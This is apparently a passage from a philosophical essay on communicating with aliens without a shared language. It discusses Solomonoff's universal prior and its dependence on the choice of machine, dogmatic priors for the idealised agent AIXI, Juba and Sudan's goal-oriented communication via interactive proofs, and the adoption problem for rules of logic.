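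This reply is reasonable for two human scientists, who could use nearly the same earlier part, but humans and aliens would each put their own science in front of the message. Muhlstein's theorems also apply to the longer sequence, because every finite body of knowledge has some machine that gives it a strange continuation. The reply works only if neither side started from such a machine.

Ebtekar and colleagues make prior knowledge part of the theory. They concede that a universal prior can be chosen to give any probabilities to sequences of a fixed length, and they suspect that "simplicity" can stand for any preference we have. They replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on everything a reasoner already has. Spelling out the text of *Hamlet* takes a long message, but someone who has memorised the play needs only the title. They prove that a universal prior adjusted in this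 way does worse than a rival method only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This is a good defence of the prior as a standard for one reasoner, but it gives up the common start because strangers have different things in memory.

Another idea is to avoid choosing a machine by averaging over all of them. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives each universal machine a weight and adds up their priors:

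P(x) = the sum of weight(U) × M_U(x) over all universal machines U

Young introduced this average to describe how a reasoner learns from separate sequences, such as a set of documents. Machines that assigned the earlier sequences a high probability get more weight when the reasoner predicts the next one. If two machines start with equal weights, and one assigns the first document eight times the probability that the other does, it has eight times the other's weight when the reasoner predicts the second document.

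Young also proved that the average is itself the universal prior of some single machine, so averaging does not provide a neutral starting point. Someone has to choose the weights, and Young acknowledges that the results depend on them just as Solomonoff's depend on the machine.

*Realism about the external world* more cautiously limits the theory's predictions to those that are the same for every universal machine. For example, a reasoner who sees only 1s will come to expect another 1 with a probability that approaches certainty, whichever machine it uses. This restriction removes the arbitrary choice of machine, but the theory then makes no prediction after ten 1s, or after any other definite number, because some machine would favour a 0 at that point.

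### When the reasoner also acts

A reasoner who only predicts sees the next symbol whether or not its prediction was right, so it can discover its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter show that this can make a bad choice of machine much more harmful for an agent than for a predictor. Their results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI uses a universal prior to predict the results of its actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

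Leike and Hutter construct a prior they call dogmatic. They start with any behavior that a program can specify, such as doing nothing. They give most of the prior's weight to a world that looks normal as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it no more reward once it does anything else. They give the rest to an ordinary universal prior, so the agent rules out no computable hypothesis.

While the agent does nothing, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no observation changes their relative weights. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent gives the punishing world a probability of about 99%. It then expects a reward of at most about 0.01 from any other action. If it expects 0.3 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, even if another action would bring the maximum reward every time. It will try another action only if the reward it expects from doing nothing falls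 to about 0.01.

A dogmatic prior can make an ideal reasoner do worse than random guessing. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each symbol it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. The prior can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts only every third symbol correctly, although guessing would be right half the time. An agent that maximizes only its next reward avoids this problem, because later punishment can't deter it.

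The test for natural machines would not reliably exclude the dogmatic one. In the example, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary machine with only seven extra bits. The ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one with little more than a description of itself and of the favoured behaviour, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

Leike and Hutter also describe a machine that makes an agent with a fixed lifetime expect every action to do equally well. The first part of every program scrambles the agent's actions before the world receives them, and all scramblings are equally likely. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. This measure also depends on the machine. AIXI has the highest score if it uses the same machine as the measure, but it can score close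 to the minimum if its machine is badly chosen. On some versions of the measure, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

The receivers of a radio message have to act as well as predict, because they must decide whether to reply. If their starting beliefs give most of the weight to a world where any reply brings destruction, they will stay silent, and what they observe while silent may never count against that belief. Exploring more would help, but Leike and Hutter point out that this would require an agent to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

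### Why no computing mind could use it

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, no mind that works by computation could use the universal prior exactly. Sterkenburg presents a simple argument for this that goes back to Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can compute the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol at each step and write down a symbol to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, because it never gives the correct symbol more than an even chance. Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns every computable sequence, so no computer can run it.

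Defenders of the universal prior treat it as a gold standard that real reasoners can approximate. Sterkenburg replies that, for any computable method of prediction, we can choose a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation. A reasoner who expects past patterns to reverse could therefore also claim to approximate the universal prior. Neth adds in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that computable approximations may lose the guarantee of eventual agreement that defenders rely on.

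Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the ideal predictor works. The predictor learns every computable pattern because it gives each one some initial weight, and every universal prior does that, whichever patterns it treats as simple. Two ideal reasoners with different machines would therefore give some weight to the same hypotheses, but they could assign very different probabilities to the next symbol.

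We need further reasons to recommend one machine over the others. Sterkenburg thinks such reasons "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about what the world is probably like. That seems right, and it leads back to Yudkowsky's position that some assumptions are better than others but every mind has to start with some. Strangers might still share useful assumptions because they evolved in similar conditions. We would have to study them to find out, because the theory of computation alone does not guarantee it.

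## The view that goals and feedback can replace a common language

Davidson, Minsky and Solomonoff each looked for something that strangers already share, such as true beliefs, simple ideas or a prior. Juba and Sudan's model requires less. One party wants something from the other and can check whether it is getting it. They proved that this check can sometimes replace a shared language.

### Bob's question and Alice's help

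Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for his computer. He might want to know whether the next player can force a win from a certain position on a very large board in the game of Hex. Alice, the extraterrestrial, can answer any such question. They take turns sending each other strings of 0s and 1s, but Bob doesn't know how to ask her a question or what her replies mean. He can toss coins and compute in polynomial time, meaning that the time he needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

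Nobody could get help from every conceivable Alice, since one might never reply and another might reply at random. Juba and Sudan also describe an Alice who tosses a coin before each reply and swaps "yes" with "no" if it lands heads. Her replies would help anyone who could see the coin, but Bob can't see it.

They therefore call Alice helpful if at least one other polynomial-time questioner, perhaps one who speaks her language, could get the right answer from her. This questioner must succeed with probability at least 2/3 on every question, whatever messages Alice received beforehand. The last condition matters because Bob will send her a lot of nonsense before he finds the right approach.

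A universal Bob gets the right answers in polynomial time from every helpful Alice, without knowing in advance which one he is talking to. No Alice, helpful or not, may lead him to a wrong answer with probability above 1/3.

### How Bob can check an answer he could not find

Bob can try different interpretations of Alice's signals, but each will give him some answer, and he can't check the answers by solving the problem himself. He needs an interactive proof, an exchange in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker checker who does not trust the prover.

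Suppose Alice says that two wines taste different. Bob can test her claim even if he can't tell them apart himself. He tosses a coin out of her sight to decide which wine to pour, then asks her which it is. If she can't tell them apart either, she has a one in two chance of being right each time, and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

The same idea works for calculations. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and suppose Bob wants to know how many of the four combinations contain at least one 1. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 for those combinations and 0 for the other, so adding its values for all four gives the answer, 3. Alice falsely says the answer is 4.

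Bob asks Alice for a formula in x alone that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, which would expose her. So she sends a false one whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. Bob then picks a whole number below a million at random, say 10. Alice's formula gives 21. Bob puts x = 10 into the original formula, adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1, and gets 10 + 1 = 11, so he knows she lied. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so at most one of the million numbers would have failed to reveal the lie.

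With 50 variables, Bob would have to add up about a quadrillion combinations. He avoids this by making Alice defend the new total in the same way, one variable at a time. If one total is false, the next is almost certainly false too. After 50 rounds no variables are left, and Bob can calculate the last value himself.

Adi Shamir extended this method to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Hex is one of them, because a program can examine the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof of this kind.

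### Trying every interpreter

An interpreter here is a program that turns Bob's questions into signals for Alice and her signals into "yes" or "no". Bob can list all possible programs in order. If Alice is helpful, at least one of them works.

For each interpreter, Bob treats Alice and the interpreter together as the prover. The interactive proof needs no richer language than "yes" and "no", because the prover's replies can always be single bits, each answering a yes-or-no question in PSPACE. Hex is PSPACE-complete, so a fast program can rewrite any question in PSPACE as a question about a Hex position. Bob therefore only needs an interpreter that gets him answers about Hex.

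If the interpreter is right, all the bits are right, and the proof of the correct answer succeeds. If the interpreter is wrong, Alice looks to Bob like a dishonest prover. Juba and Sudan use a proof system designed to guard against dishonest provers, so she will almost certainly fail to prove anything false, and Bob goes on to the next interpreter.

Some programs never finish, so Bob can't run each one to the end before starting the next. He works in phases, and in each phase he gives earlier programs more time. In the third phase, for example, the first program gets four steps, the second gets two and the third gets one. The right interpreter eventually gets all the time it needs. Bob also works on the problem without Alice, which may take him a very long time but guarantees an answer if she is no help.

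### What Juba and Sudan proved

The method shows that there is a universal Bob for every PSPACE-complete problem. He and Alice need no common language.

For problems outside PSPACE, such as deciding whether a given program will ever stop, no Bob can succeed with every helpful Alice. This holds at least if any quickly computable recoding of a helpful Alice's language also counts as a possible alien language. If no Alice could fool Bob, a computer could solve the problem in polynomial memory by working out how Bob would respond to the most persuasive possible messages, so the problem would be in PSPACE. Therefore, for any problem outside PSPACE, some Alice can fool him on some question.

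That Alice may not be helpful, but we can make a helpful one who also fools Bob. If the longest message Bob sends while the first Alice fools him has 500 bits, the new Alice treats messages of up to 500 bits exactly as the first did. When a message starts with 501 zeros, she ignores the zeros and answers the rest as a helpful Alice would. Anyone who knows about the zeros can get the right answers from her, but Bob still goes wrong. Juba and Sudan start with a Bob and describe an Alice who misleads him, just as Yudkowsky, in his argument about the grey man, starts with an argument and describes a mind that rejects it.

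Bob's search time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest interpreter that works. In their last main result, Juba and Sudan proved that no method avoids this in general, assuming that some problems in PSPACE are too hard for fast randomised computation. The search still counts as polynomial time under their definition, because the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the length of Bob's question.

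The proof uses passwords. Suppose Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular string of 30 bits. An interpreter that adds the string is only slightly longer than one that doesn't, but there are about a billion (2^30) possible strings. At one try per second, Bob would need up to 34 years to find the right one. If Alice lived ten light years away and he waited for a reply each time, he would need up to 21 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. He could save time by sending many passwords in one transmission, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords. Trying every 100-bit password at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

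Thirty bits isn't enough for a four-letter word at eight bits per letter, and an interpreter for a whole alien language would presumably be far longer. The theorem shows that Bob can't be both fast and ready for every alien language, though it doesn't show that every one is this hard to find. We should therefore read the success in PSPACE as a proof that a common language is unnecessary in principle, not as a practical method.

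### Goals of every kind

Few conversations are about hard computations. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extends the approach to goals in general. They compare their model to Wittgenstein's language games, such as the one in which a builder calls "slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. On this view, the meaning of the call lies in what it achieves.

The user is the party with the goal, the server is the party that may help, and the environment is everything else. Madhu Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* gives the example of a tourist (the user) who asks a local resident (the server) for directions in a city (the environment) where she doesn't know the language. An imaginary referee watches the environment and decides whether the tourist has reached her destination, so we can define the goal without mentioning anyone's language.

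The tourist can't consult the referee, so she needs sensing, her own way of telling whether she is making progress. As Sudan points out, she must at least recognise her destination when she gets there. Otherwise she could follow a wrong translation of the directions to some other place and never discover the mistake.

Sensing has to be both safe and viable. It is safe if failure always leads to a negative signal eventually. It is viable with a particular server if some way of dealing with that server leads to lasting positive signals. Constant positive signals would make sensing viable but not safe, and constant negative signals would do the reverse.

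Goldreich and colleagues proved that good enough sensing gives the user a universal strategy, which works with every helpful server in a given class. The user tries a list of interpretations in order. It allows time for the effects of earlier mistakes to pass, then drops the current interpretation if sensing signals failure. Each wrong interpretation does limited damage. Once the user reaches one that works, it keeps using it, although it may never know that its search is over. The user can put the most likely interpretations first, and a bad guess about the order will delay success but not prevent it.

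The server doesn't need more computing power than the user to be helpful. A printer is useful because it can put ink on paper, and a distant weather station is useful because it can take readings where the user isn't. An alien with less computing power than ours could still help us if it could see or do something we couldn't.

### When sensing is necessary

Goldreich and colleagues give the example of two printers, one that prints each bit it receives and one that prints the opposite bit. If the user can't see the output, no strategy works with both printers, because any message that makes one print correctly makes the other print wrongly. If the user can see the output, it can try one method, check the first bit, and switch methods if that bit is wrong.

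Sensing is always necessary for a goal that the user has to achieve once and then stop. A user that reliably stops only after succeeding must have some way of telling when to stop, which is already a form of sensing. Juba states in *Compatibility among Diversity* that some strategy works with every server in a set if and only if there is sensing that is safe with all of them and viable with each.

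In an endless series of tasks, the user can sometimes succeed without feedback. Suppose that in each task a certain message must reach the environment through the server, and that wrong messages do no harm. The user can try the first interpretation on a list in the first task, the first two in the second, the first three in the third, and so on. If the seventh interpretation is right and the server responds to it reliably, every task from the seventh onwards will succeed, though the user never learns which interpretation worked.

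Goldreich and colleagues also proved that if a sensing method makes a bounded number of errors and is safe with all helpful servers, it is safe with every server, including malicious ones. For any malicious server, there is a helpful one that responds to short messages the same way and helps only users who send long ones. So a user who wants to be ready for every helpful server can't relax its checks by assuming the server is helpful.

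### Faster methods with stronger assumptions

If a password is meant to keep strangers out, Bob isn't at fault for failing to get past it quickly. But Alice may expect any intelligent being to guess how to begin. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, reject the idea of capturing this expectation by requiring her to use an interpreter with a short description, because a description that is short for her may be long for Bob. Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine for the same reason.

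They instead give each side beliefs about which interpreters people are likely to use. We measure how well the beliefs agree by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each interpreter and adding up the results. In this example, the agreement is 20%.

| Interpreter | Probability Alice gives it | Probability Bob gives it | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 0% | 0% |
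| C | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Bob picks interpreters at random, weighted by his own beliefs. If Alice works well with A, B and C, he will need about five tries on average to find one that works. In general, his search time grows at most as a fixed power of 1 divided by the agreement. If he can't choose between two theories of what Alice finds natural, he can give each half the weight, which slows him down by only a constant factor.

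This explains how people and computers can often communicate quickly with unfamiliar partners, but strangers may have no beliefs in common. If the agreement were only one in 2^100, Bob would again face a hopeless search. This problem can't be avoided. Juba and Vempala proved in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* that when all the servers in a class look alike until the user does something right, the user can't be efficient with all of them unless some single set of beliefs would make them all easy to deal with.

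Shared beliefs can also make messages shorter. Sudan describes a method for a sender and a receiver who assign different probabilities to the possible messages. If their probabilities for any message never differ by more than a factor of eight, the method adds about six bits plus a constant to the average message length. But they must share a source of random numbers and agree on the method beforehand.

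Juba and Vempala consider another assumption, that both the goal and the behaviour needed to achieve it are simple. In the goals they study, the user receives a message, replies once and soon learns whether the reply was right. They prove that finding a universal strategy for such goals is the same problem as online learning, in which a learner answers a series of questions and finds out after each answer whether it was right. For example, the right reply may be "yes" whenever a weighted sum of the numbers in a message reaches a threshold. A user who doesn't know the weights can learn to reply correctly after a number of mistakes that grows only as a fixed power of the rule's length.

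But yes-or-no feedback is often too little. Suppose the user receives 30 bits and must reply with 30 bits, each showing whether a certain selection of the received bits contains an odd number of 1s. If the user learns only whether the whole reply was right, it may make more than 500 million mistakes. If the feedback also identifies one wrong bit in each failed reply, the user can learn to reply correctly after at most 900 mistakes. Showing strangers where a mistake is may therefore help them more than only telling them that they made one.

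### Whether success is understanding

Speakers can achieve a goal and still have large misunderstandings. In Juba and Sudan's example, the two speakers with the faulty dictionary may never notice that they have swapped "left" with "right" if they only talk. If one asks the other to put a box on the left-hand shelf and then looks at the shelves, the mistake is immediately obvious. A goal corrects a misunderstanding only if the misunderstanding affects the result and the user can observe the result.

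Juba and Sudan accept this limit. They say we should not conclude that Bob has learned Alice's language just because he has obtained his answer. Sudan adds that the tourist will never learn words that don't come up when people give directions, and doesn't consider this a failure. Juba cites Quine's indeterminacy of translation as a reason to aim at effects rather than meanings.

Achieving a shared goal seems reasonable as a standard for successful cooperation, but it is too weak as a definition of understanding. A tourist who finds the station by following a resident's gestures may have no idea that the resident also said a strike has stopped the trains. Someone who succeeds at many different goals is much more likely to understand, because a wrong interpretation has more chances to cause a failure. No amount of success could distinguish between interpretations that agree about every observable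 result, but those interpretations would also never lead to different actions.

The interactive proof gives Bob excellent reason to believe that the next player can win the game of Hex, though he may not understand Alice's language or know the winning moves. An alien can therefore convince us of something we could not have worked out ourselves, even if we share no language with it and do not trust it.

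But Alice convinces Bob only because he already accepts the arithmetic and the reasoning about chance that he uses in the check. A Bob who rejected those would gain nothing from the exchange, so the theorem doesn't provide an argument that would convince every mind. It does show that Alice doesn't need to share Bob's standards, as long as her behaviour can pass his test.

### What helpfulness assumes about the alien

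The condition that Alice be "helpful" excludes many aliens, because it requires that someone be able to get help from her after any earlier conversation, however rude or confusing. An Alice who breaks off contact permanently after the first insult is not helpful, and neither is one who loses interest after a thousand meaningless messages. Humans would often fail this test. The basic model also assumes that each side knows when the other has finished a message, which Juba and Sudan admit is questionable for communication between planets.

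The general theorem also requires an environment in which success remains possible after the user's mistakes. Juba mentions the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that failed because one team's software used imperial units and another team's expected metric ones. The failure revealed the misunderstanding too late to try again. A universal user tries every interpretation on its list that comes before a successful one, including one that turns a greeting into a threat. By contrast, Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent avoids the experiments that would correct its beliefs.

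Aliens may also want something for themselves. Juba and Sudan (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, hold that communication without a common language is feasible if the parties' goals are "verifiable and compatible". Goldreich and colleagues consider the case where each side has its own goal. Both sides will succeed if each uses a universal strategy that also counts as helpful to the other. A universal strategy may not be helpful, because a party that is testing interpretations can confuse the other side. Goldreich and colleagues leave open when suitable pairs of strategies exist. So Minsky's condition that the aliens must have a motive to cooperate still applies.

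### When we cannot check or cannot reply

Some goals give no usable feedback. If the radio message describes a war on the senders' planet a million years ago, we may be unable to check by observation whether we have read it correctly, or whether it is true. Several interpretations could each produce a coherent history, and we would have to choose between them by their simplicity or by our beliefs about the senders.

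A prediction is better. If the message says that a certain star will dim, different interpretations may give different stars or dates, and astronomers can test them all by watching the sky. They don't need to reply to the senders, though they may have to wait years for the result. A single success could be luck, so they would need several before relying on an interpretation.

Distance slows the exchange even when replies are possible. If Alice lives ten light years away, a 50-round interactive proof takes a thousand years for each interpreter that completes every round. Bob can't send all his questions at once, because in proofs like the one above, a dishonest prover who knew the later random numbers could prepare her lies to fit them.

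A sender who can never receive a reply can still include tests in the message. Juba and Sudan suggest that the sender, Alice, send a puzzle first and the solution later. For example, she might describe a procedure that turns a secret 100-bit string into a 10,000-bit string that looks random. She would then send the long string, and finally the secret with a record of the calculation. Before the solution arrives, the receiver, Bob, can't find a description of the long string that is much shorter than the string itself. Afterwards, he can replace both the long string and the record with the procedure and the 100-bit secret.

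A random signal would almost never behave like this, so Bob would have good evidence that the sender can set a hard puzzle and explain the answer. He would also have learned how the sender writes down procedures, since he could run the procedure and compare the results. But the test covers only computation, so it gives him no way to learn what the sender calls a star or a war. Juba and Sudan doubt that Lincos, which was also designed for one-way messages, has solved that problem.

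## Can an argument give a mind a rule of inference it lacks?

Alice can convince Bob about a game of Hex only because Bob already reasons in certain ways. If he lacked a rule of inference that his check requires, she might try to supply it by stating it in her message. In 1895 the logician Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue that suggests why this might fail.

### The Tortoise's notebook

In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles wants a Tortoise to accept a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

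- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant the missing statement, which they call C. The Tortoise grants C, then asks why it must accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another statement, D, and grants that too.

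Achilles says that logic would force the Tortoise to accept Z if it still refused. The Tortoise asks him to write that down too, so Achilles adds E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Months later he has written a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Z followed from A and B at the start, so the argument never needed another premise. The Tortoise accepts statements but never infers a new one from them. When Achilles writes the rule down as C, he gives the Tortoise another statement, and it would need another rule to infer Z from A, B and C. If he writes down that rule too, the same thing happens again. Adding more statements can't solve the problem, because a reasoner can accept a statement of a rule without using the rule.

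Abeles and Moktefi (2017) write in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody published a response to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. In *Created Already In Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky draws a lesson from it about minds in general. He says the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", a process that adds Y to its beliefs whenever they already include X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such process either. He concludes that a mind must be "created already in motion", because no argument can start a process in something static.

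This is true of rocks, but it doesn't settle how much a mind needs at the start. If a reasoner has many working rules and lacks only one, an argument that relies on those rules might be able to supply the missing one.

### Harry and the raven

Saul Kripke lectured on this problem in 1974, arguing against the idea that we can choose a logic as we choose a scientific theory. Quine had held that experience could lead us to revise even the laws of logic, and Hilary Putnam had proposed changing them to make sense of quantum mechanics. *The Question of Logic* (Kripke, 2024), which comes from those lectures, argues that we need logical principles to work out what follows from any theory, including a theory of logic.

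Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem. *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* (Birman, 2023) defines adopting a principle as accepting it and then, because of that acceptance, beginning to infer in accordance with it. She and Kripke claim that nobody can adopt certain basic principles. Adopting one would be unnecessary for people who already infer in accordance with it and impossible for everyone else.

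Padró's example is Harry, who has never inferred from a statement about all things of some kind to a statement about one of them. He believes that all ravens are black. There is a raven in a closed box, and he says he doesn't know its colour. We tell him that all universal statements imply each of their instances. He trusts us and accepts this. To use it, he would have to reason as follows:

1. All universal statements imply each of their instances.
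2. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement.
3. Therefore "All ravens are black" implies each of its instances.

Reaching line 3 requires applying a claim about all universal statements to one of them. Harry never makes that kind of inference, so he cannot reach the conclusion about the raven.

Modus ponens raises the same difficulty. We might state it as "if you accept X, and you accept 'if X then Y', accept Y". This is an "if" statement, and a person who never acts on "if" statements cannot apply it. In *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, Finn calls rules like these self-governing, because a statement of the rule has the form that the rule is about.

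An argument can give a mind most other rules. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, imagines Carrie, who uses modus ponens and infers instances from "all" statements, but has never inferred "A or B" from A. Someone uses a truth table to persuade her that for all statements A and B, if she accepts A, she should accept "A or B". She applies this to "my name is Carrie" and "0 = 1". Since she accepts that her name is Carrie, she infers "my name is Carrie or 0 = 1" by modus ponens. Carrie has acquired a new rule by argument, so the adoption problem concerns only the few rules that we use to apply other rules.

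### Following a rule without inferring from it

Harry's failure depends on an assumption about how a stated rule could help him, which Fairbank and Hlobil (2025) set out in their survey *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*. The assumption is that he must make one inference from the principle to the statement about ravens before he can make a second from that statement to the raven in the box.

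Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, doubt that following a rule always involves an inference of this kind. A chess player who wants to castle may well check the conditions for castling and infer that she is allowed to. But if we followed every rule this way, and every inference consisted in following a rule, each inference would require another one before it, and nobody could ever complete one. Carroll's regress would then stop all reasoning, including that of people who readily accept Z.

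At least some rules must therefore guide us more directly. Boghossian and Wright describe a tennis player who decides to go to the net after his first serve but stay back after his second. He can act on this policy throughout a match without working out each time what it requires. Perhaps Harry could act on his new principle as directly.

They also describe a different obstacle, which arises even if he could. Harry must already understand "all" in some sense, or he could not understand the principle. Perhaps he looks over a tray and correctly says that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but infers nothing about any single biscuit. When we tell him that *all* universal statements imply their instances, he will take "all" in his own limited sense, so the principle will give him no reason to do anything new. If his sense of "all" did give him a reason, he would be discovering something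 he was already committed to rather than adopting a new rule.

We could try to avoid the word "all" by telling him that if there is no raven that isn't black, then this raven is black. Boghossian and Wright reply that we would then rely on "not" and "there is", which raise the same question. This seems a more serious obstacle than the original one for anyone who wants to teach logic by radio. Even a perfect translation of the senders' explanation of "all" would contain some basic logical word, and readers who lacked the concept it expresses would not learn it from the explanation.

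Lixandru (2025), in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, accepts that Harry lacks the concept but denies that this is a special problem about logic. Children learn numbers by counting rather than from axioms, and the axioms later turn out to describe what they do. Lixandru suggests that Harry could learn "all" by playing games of seeking and finding, an idea from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. In such a game, a player who says that all the ravens are black loses if an opponent finds one that isn't. Harry would soon learn that when he makes a claim about all the ravens, any one of them could make him lose.

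### Learning to infer by practice

Devitt and Roberts (2023) argue in *Changing Our Logic* that inferring is a skill, like high jumping. An athlete learning the Fosbury Flop, in which the jumper goes over the bar backwards, may begin with a description of it, but the description is no use without practice. Knowing the description and being able to do the jump are different kinds of knowledge. Devitt and Roberts accuse Padró of ruling out practice from the start, which would make it impossible to learn any skill from a description.

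They first considered whether Harry could train himself and found that he can't. He would need an instruction such as "whenever you want to know about a particular thing, and you believe something about all things of its kind, infer that it is true of this one". This instruction is general and conditional, so to follow it he must apply it to the case of the raven and act because its condition holds. That again requires steps very like the ones he lacks.

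A coach can solve this. She waits until Harry believes that all ravens are black and that there is a raven in the box, and wants to know its colour. Then she tells him to infer that it is black. She repeats this with many other examples until he begins to draw such conclusions unprompted. Harry hired her because he accepted the principle, so Devitt and Roberts count this as a rational way of adopting it. They concede that such a pupil is hard to imagine. He would have to be advanced enough to understand a principle of logic, yet lack a habit of reasoning that our ancestors probably had millions of years ago.

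Kripke and Padró could reply that Harry got his new habit from the coach, not from the principle. This seems fair, since someone who had never heard of the principle could go through the same exercises and acquire the same habit. Devitt and Roberts have shown that Harry can have a good reason to seek training, but that reason does not produce the new inferences by itself.

Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, gives the stated rule a larger role in learning. In Nava's example, Irene is learning chess. At first she recalls how a knight moves and works out that hers can go from b3 to c5. The stated rule guides her, but she applies it using other rules, such as modus ponens. After enough games, she simply sees where the knight can go. She has adopted the knight rule only when she no longer needs the extra steps.

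This explains how people learn most new rules. It can work even for basic rules if the learner already has a restricted version. In Fiore's example, Barry infers from "all" to an instance when the subject is statements, but never when it is ravens or anything else outside language. Line 3 of Harry's reasoning is about statements, so Barry can reach it and then conclude that the raven in the box is black. Nava holds that any familiar rule of logic can be adopted this way, because some restricted version will always be enough. But this solution doesn't help Harry, because he has no version of the rule at all.

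### How much of logic the problem affects

Few people or aliens are likely to be in Harry's position. In *How to Adopt a Logic*, Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) work out what a reasoner needs to adopt a new rule from a statement of it. In the cases they examine, the reasoner needs modus ponens and the ability to put particular expressions into a general pattern, which they call schematic substitution. Schematic substitution is a much weaker ability than inferring from "all" to an instance on every subject. Anyone who understands "Sam kisses Martin" and can therefore understand "Martin kisses Sam" already has something like it. The senders and receivers of a radio message probably have it too if their languages build sentences out of reusable parts.

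Cohnitz and Nicolai also point out that most proposals to change logic are proposals to stop using a rule. A mathematician who gives up the law of excluded middle doesn't have to acquire a new rule. Nava adds that if we need certain rules in order to learn any others, we would lose a lot by giving one of those up, so the adoption problem may also affect some proposals to drop rules. Excluded middle, though, is not a rule we need in order to learn others.

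Fiore agrees with Kripke that our most basic habits of inference can't have begun when someone accepted a list of principles and drew the consequences, because drawing consequences already required those habits. Devitt and Roberts suggest that these habits came from evolution and from learning by experience what works. Evolution and experience could have produced similar habits on other planets.

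### Persuading a mind and rebuilding it

A person who wants a mind to have a new rule of inference can persuade it, train it or rebuild it. Carrie's teacher persuades her, so she gets the new rule by using rules she already has, and she can check the truth table for mistakes before she agrees. Harry, whose coach trains him, doesn't need to have the rule beforehand, but he must understand what it is to infer something, follow simple orders and be the kind of creature that repetition changes. Nava also describes Oshi, who takes a pill that alters his brain so that he can use a rule he never learned, without any reasoning on his part.

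Methods that rely less on a mind's own reasoning can change more kinds of mind, but their success is weaker evidence that the new rule is good. A chemist who could make Oshi's pill could presumably also make one that caused Oshi to infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". A coach could drill Harry in the same fallacy. Persuasion can also spread bad rules, since Carrie might trust a careless teacher, but she at least has some means of catching the error.

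An engineer could likewise remove the little grey man in Yudkowsky's transistor example. The mind would then assent to the argument, but the argument would not have caused the assent. So even if we could make every mind agree with us, given enough access to its machinery, that would not refute the claim that no argument convinces every mind.

Training lies between the two and is difficult to do by radio. Harry's coach has to know what Harry believes and wants to find out at that moment. The senders of a one-way message know neither of these things about their readers. They could fill the message with worked examples and hope that the readers treat them as exercises, but this would help only readers who already learn from examples.

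### Two logics for the same numbers

Reasoners who have modus ponens and can apply general statements may still disagree about other rules. The best-understood case is the dispute over excluded middle ("A or not A"), which classical logicians accept and intuitionists don't.

Let A be the statement that the decimal digits of π contain a thousand 7s in a row. A classical mathematician accepts "A or not A" immediately, since the run of 7s is either there or not. For an intuitionist, a proof of an "or" statement must provide a proof of one of its two sides. Proving A would require finding the run or giving a method that is sure to find it, and proving not-A would require deriving a contradiction from the assumption that the run exists. An intuitionist who can do neither will not assert "A or not A".

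But intuitionists don't say that "A or not A" is false either, because they can refute its denial. Suppose it were false. Then A could not be true, since that would make "A or not A" true. So not-A holds. But that also makes "A or not A" true, which contradicts the supposition. Intuitionists and classical mathematicians both accept this as a proof of "not not (A or not A)", but only classical mathematicians then cancel the two "nots" to conclude "A or not A".

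### Translating classical proofs

In 1933 Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a way to translate every proof in Peano arithmetic, which uses classical logic, into one that an intuitionist accepts. The translated proof is in Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms about numbers but uses intuitionistic logic. The translation leaves equations unchanged and rewrites "or" and "some". In the table, A′ stands for the translation of A.

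| Classical statement | Translation |
|---|---|
| An equation, such as 2 + 3 = 5 | The same equation |
| A and B | A′ and B′ |
| If A then B | If A′ then B′ |
| Not A | Not A′ |
| Every number has property P | Every number has P′ |
| A or B | Not both not-A′ and not-B′ |
| Some number has property P | Not every number lacks P′ |

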